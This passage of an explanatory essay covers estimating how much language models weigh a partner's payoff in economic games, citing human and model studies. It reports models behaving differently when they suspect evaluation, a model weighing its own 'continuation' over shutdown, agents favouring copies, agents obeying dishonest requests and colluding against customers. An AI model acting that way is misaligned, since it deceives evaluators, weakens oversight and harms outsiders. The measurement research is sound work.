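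These calculations treat the percentages as exact. If each came from 100 choices, the margin of error on A's *a* would be about ±0.12. B's k would be indistinguishable from zero, which would mean B might be choosing at random, and random choices give no information about *a*. An experimenter would need roughly 1,500 choices from each model at each return to have an 80% chance of showing that B's *a* is lower than A's. Those choices should be spread over many wordings, because repeating one prompt 1,500 times measures only the response to that prompt.

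### More returns, and separate returns

Checking whether the equation is right takes a third return, because two are just enough to calculate *a* and k. For Model A, the equation predicts contributions 54% of the time at m = 0.8 and 77% at m = 1. If A instead contributed 30% of the time at every return below 1 and 90% at every return above 1, it would be deciding by whether contributing is profitable, with some mistakes, and giving no weight to how much the partner gains.

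Even with a dozen returns, we couldn't tell whether a player responds to its own payoff or its partner's, because raising m improves both payoffs from contributing at the same time. For example, a selfish player that leans towards contributing out of habit might have log-odds of b + k(m − 1). With b at 1.18 and k at 5.07, it would contribute exactly as often as Model A at every value of m. The test at m = 0.4 detects a strong habit but not one this mild.

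The solution is to set the two returns separately. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) gave contributors one return on each token they contributed (the internal return) and gave the other group members a different one (the external return). An earlier version, *Altruism and Noisy Behavior in One-Shot Public Goods Experiments*, reports that people's contributions generally rose with the external return across ten one-shot treatments. The next table applies the method to the two explanations of Model A's choices.

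| Contributor's return | Partner's return | If A puts a weight of 0.30 on the partner's payoff | If A is selfish with a habit of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 17% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 47% | 30% |
| 1 | −1 | 23% | 77% |

In the last row, contributing leaves the player's payoff unchanged and takes a token from the partner. This free-harm condition distinguishes the two explanations best and is easy to add to a test that already includes free help.

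### Estimates from people

Economists have made this kind of estimate for individual people. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had 97 students at the University of Nottingham play 64 games as second movers, choosing what to do if the first mover cooperated. R was always 500 points, while T ranged from 400 to 1,000 and S from 20 to 180. For each student, the researchers estimated a weight on the partner's payoff, the amount of noise in the student's choices and a constant leaning towards cooperating or defecting. Their simulations showed that if people have such a leaning, omitting it from the model severely biases the estimated weight.

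In 16 of the games T was 400, so a second mover earned 100 points more by cooperating. Defecting would have put the student far ahead of the first mover and cost £2 if that game was selected for payment. A student who mainly wanted to beat the first mover would have defected, but the students cooperated 97% of the time, which is evidence against widespread spite. They also cooperated fairly often when T was 600 and cooperating lost them 100 points. If they had been selfish and careless, they should have cooperated in these games about as rarely as they defected when T was 400, although their expectations about the first mover complicate the comparison.

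Baader and colleagues could estimate the weight for 70 of the students. On average, these students gave the partner's payoff 41% of the total weight and their own 59%, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.7. The weight was significantly positive for 64 of them. A model with only selfishness and noise predicted 80% of their choices, and adding concern for the partner raised this to 89%. The second model also did better on a measure that penalizes extra numbers, which always improve the fit somewhat.

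The researchers left 27 of the 97 students out of the average, including 12 who always took the higher payoff and 6 who always cooperated. The method fails for these 18 because a perfectly consistent player has infinite log-odds. Experimenters will often meet this problem when testing language models. They can respond by testing more values of the return until the model's choice switches, which places *a* between two thresholds.

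### Where the equation fails

A fixed *a* can't describe a player whose goodwill depends on whether it is ahead or behind. In the Nottingham games, first movers could only finish level with second movers or behind them, and they put an average weight slightly below zero on their partner's payoff. The second movers were different people, but the lower weight among first movers fits other evidence that people care less about someone who is ahead of them.

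Conditional cooperation is a worse problem. Suppose a model always copies its partner, and half of its partners contribute. It will contribute 50% of the time at every return, so the estimated k will be zero, the same as if it chose by tossing a coin. Estimating the equation separately for each choice the partner might make would reveal the copying.

Wording can also make the estimate misleading. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, cooperated in Cobben and colleagues' dilemma stories but not in their payoff tables. Pooling the two sets would give a moderate *a* that described the model's behaviour in neither. An experimenter should therefore estimate *a* for each wording and report the spread.

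### Tests of language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and errors together for three models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played a public goods game with separate returns and two other dilemmas, for one to five rounds, with scripted partners. The estimates allow for several kinds of error, including failing to plan ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. The study used 500 versions of each game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which helped distinguish noise from preference.

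When the prompt didn't specify what to value, all three models put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in the games. In separate one-off choices about how to allocate money, the same models weighted their own and the other party's payoffs about equally. Estimates of these weights from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but estimates from the allocation tasks consistently underestimated how much the models earned for themselves in the games.

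Strategic games may make models more selfish, or the models may have concluded that they were playing against a program whose earnings didn't matter, because the prompts disclosed the rule each partner followed. Repeating the games with another agent as the partner would help distinguish these explanations. The design was also poorly suited to finding spite, because every public goods game was a dilemma and the weight on the partner's payoff couldn't go below zero.

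In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) changed what a model could gain from cooperating while keeping its partner the same. The models earned credits in an imaginary environment that charged 10 credits a round for upkeep and shut down any model whose balance fell below zero. Each model chose between packages that assigned tasks and credits to itself and to another model. In one condition the other model would never learn of the choice, and in another, future partners would see it.

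OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave up more credits and more of its preferred tasks when its choices were public, so part of its cooperation was meant to build its reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every other model as highly as its own, and publicity made little difference to its choices. Perrault and Wilder reasonably conclude that Fable's cooperation was mostly not a means to some later benefit. But the result doesn't rule out a habit of choosing the package that looks generous, because publicity would make just as little difference to that habit.

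Their comparison of partners is harder to interpret. Sol was often willing to be shut down so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did this for a "fork", although the prompt described both as having the same full history. Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence of concern for others that depends on closeness. But the difference could also reflect self-interest, if the model regards a continuation as itself. A test of goodwill therefore needs a partner that the model clearly regards as separate from itself.

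### Whether points mean anything to a model

Experimenters pay people, but they only tell a model that it has earned points. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that it isn't clear what models want. They suggest relying on models' willingness to play a role, training models to value an invented currency, or rewarding them with tasks they prefer. In their experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up some credits to do data annotation instead of tutoring, while Fable preferred a mixture of tasks.

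Preferred tasks have an advantage over credits because a model has less reason to expect something in return for giving its partner more pleasant tasks. Fable nearly always accepted less attractive tasks so that the other model could have better ones. Sol did so about half the time for its own continuation and less often for others. But the tasks belonged to the same fictional environment as the credits, so using them only partly answers the objection.

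The constructed example also suggests a way to check whether a model responds to points. If it did not, changing its own return would not affect its choices and k would be close to zero. A large k shows that the model acts as if points matter. This is enough to estimate how the model trades its own points against a partner's, but not to predict what it would do with a company's money.

### Obedience and duty to a client

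If a prompt gives a model a goal, the test may measure how well the model follows instructions. Abels and colleagues also gave their models written personas with different priorities. On average, models told to care only about themselves put 5% of the weight on their partner's payoff and the rest on their own, while models told to care only about their partner put 93% on the partner's payoff. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), a study of older models, found that selfish and unselfish personas changed play in trust games more than the choice of model or game did.

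A high score in the information-sharing game that Yadav and colleagues designed could also come from obedience to the prompt. A tester can check this by running the game three times, with no stated goal, with a selfish goal and with a group goal. The result with no goal comes closest to measuring the model's disposition, and the other two show how much the prompt can change that result. No prompt is perfectly neutral, since calling something a game may suggest that the model should try to win.

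Free-help and common-interest conditions are the fairest tests of an agent that acts for a client. If the tokens belong to the client, contributing them at m = 0.6 gives away the client's money, so an agent that refuses may simply be loyal. Loyalty doesn't excuse withholding them at m = 1.2, because that lowers the client's payoff as well as the partner's. It also doesn't excuse refusing help that is free to the client, unless the partner is a competitor whose gain would hurt the client later.

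At returns below 1, a better measure for such an agent is how closely its *a* matches the one its client would want. Abels and colleagues measured this by comparing intended and estimated weights. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across their three games, but some estimated weights were far from the intended ones. Models told to care only about the environment gave it 88% of the weight in the public goods game and 42% in a game about sharing a limited resource.

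An agent can also be too loyal to its client. Affonso cites research by Köbis and colleagues in which language-model agents complied with dishonest requests 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. An evaluation that counted every departure from the client's wishes as a failure would rate those agents highly.

### Recognizing the game or the test

A model's training data probably includes thousands of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may give the textbook answer without using the payoffs in the prompt. Neutral labels like Affonso's help, and so might new cover stories, which Affonso registered but didn't run on a large scale. Unfamiliar payoffs, such as a public goods game with a return of 0.6 for one player and 1.2 for the other, probably help more because they have no well-known solution.

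It is harder to prevent a model from recognizing that the situation is a test. Perrault and Wilder searched 400 responses from each model for any mention of an evaluation, a simulation or a test.

| Model | Partner not informed | Choices public | Told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 1% across all three conditions | | |

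In the last column, most responses didn't mention an evaluation even when the prompt had announced one, so silence is weak evidence that a model doesn't think it is being tested. The researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries of the other two models' reasoning, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

Sol and GLM became less generous when told they were being evaluated. The announcement also defined success as a high average number of credits, so the models may have been pursuing that goal. An experimenter could separate the effect of being evaluated from the effect of the stated goal by announcing a test without saying what counts as success.

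Comparing contributions at different returns gives some protection against a model that contributes more when it suspects a test. If it contributes more at every return, it looks like the habit in the constructed example, and the comparison can detect it. But a capable model that wanted to appear kind would contribute more when its partner had more to gain, which would raise its estimated *a*. No choice of payoffs can reveal this, so the best available check is to compare the estimate with the model's behaviour in realistic work where it has less reason to suspect a test.

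Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably separate disposition from incentive. Perrault and Wilder found that when GLM cooperated more because its choices were public, it usually mentioned reputation. But in several settings, Sol's reasoning summaries hardly reflected the changes in its behaviour.

### The case for measuring behaviour alone

Some researchers would set motives aside. *CoopEval* (2026) calls its approach "morality-agnostic". It takes one-shot dilemmas, adds mechanisms that can sustain cooperation even among perfectly selfish agents, and measures how well models cooperate under each mechanism. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that tunes the rewards in a public goods game until universal cooperation is an equilibrium. On this view, a company that can arrange a return above 1 doesn't need to estimate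 *a*, as long as its agents reliably notice which choice has the highest payoff for them.

This view has a lot in its favour. Developers can directly check how a model behaves under known incentives, whereas estimates of its goodwill have varied with the wording, the partner and the type of task. Perrault and Wilder themselves say that current models don't have very "sticky" dispositions, and expect their results to have limited value for predicting behaviour in new settings.

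The weakness of relying on incentives is that they don't stay as designed in deployment. Monitoring fails, a partner's goals change, or an agent finds an action that the incentives don't cover. Perrault and Wilder give the example of an agent that cooperates with its copies. An agent that does so because the copies share its goals should stop when their interests diverge, while one that cares about the group for its own sake should continue. Watching either agent while it and its copies have the same interests wouldn't reveal which kind it is.

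The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because *a* also summarises behaviour. It is useful only if an estimate from some returns predicts choices at other returns that the experimenter held back. A developer with limited time should first test the incentives the agent will actually face, then the most likely ways those incentives could fail, such as a return that drops below 1 or a record of choices that nobody reads. Estimating *a* becomes worthwhile when there are too many possible failures to test one by one.

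### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Two sellers earn more if both keep their prices high than if both cut them, but each would earn the most by cutting prices alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers in which the cooperative choice is to collude, so goodwill between them harms their customers, who pay higher prices.

Collusion doesn't require goodwill, though. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs arrived at collusive prices without anyone programming them to. Repeated play can give selfish sellers enough reason to collude, so a high price is no better evidence of motive than any other cooperative choice in a repeated game.

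To find out whether a model cares about outsiders, an experimenter can add a third party who loses *h* for each token contributed. Suppose Model A gives this outsider the same weight as its partner, 0.30. At m = 1.2, each token gains the two players a total of 1.4, so contributing lowers the total for all three people once *h* exceeds 1.4. Model A will still contribute more often than not until *h* reaches about 1.9, because it gives its own payoff more weight than the outsider's. A player who is selfish or cares only about its partner contributes however large *h* is. Varying *h* therefore lets the experimenter estimate the weight on outsiders separately, which can't be estimated from a score based on the two players' payoffs.

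Perrault and Wilder raise a similar question about a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of the OpenAI agents involved appeared to sacrifice their own chances of completing their task to help the group. These agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped because other agents' success served their own goals. Perrault and Wilder think it would be difficult to tell which from the public evidence.
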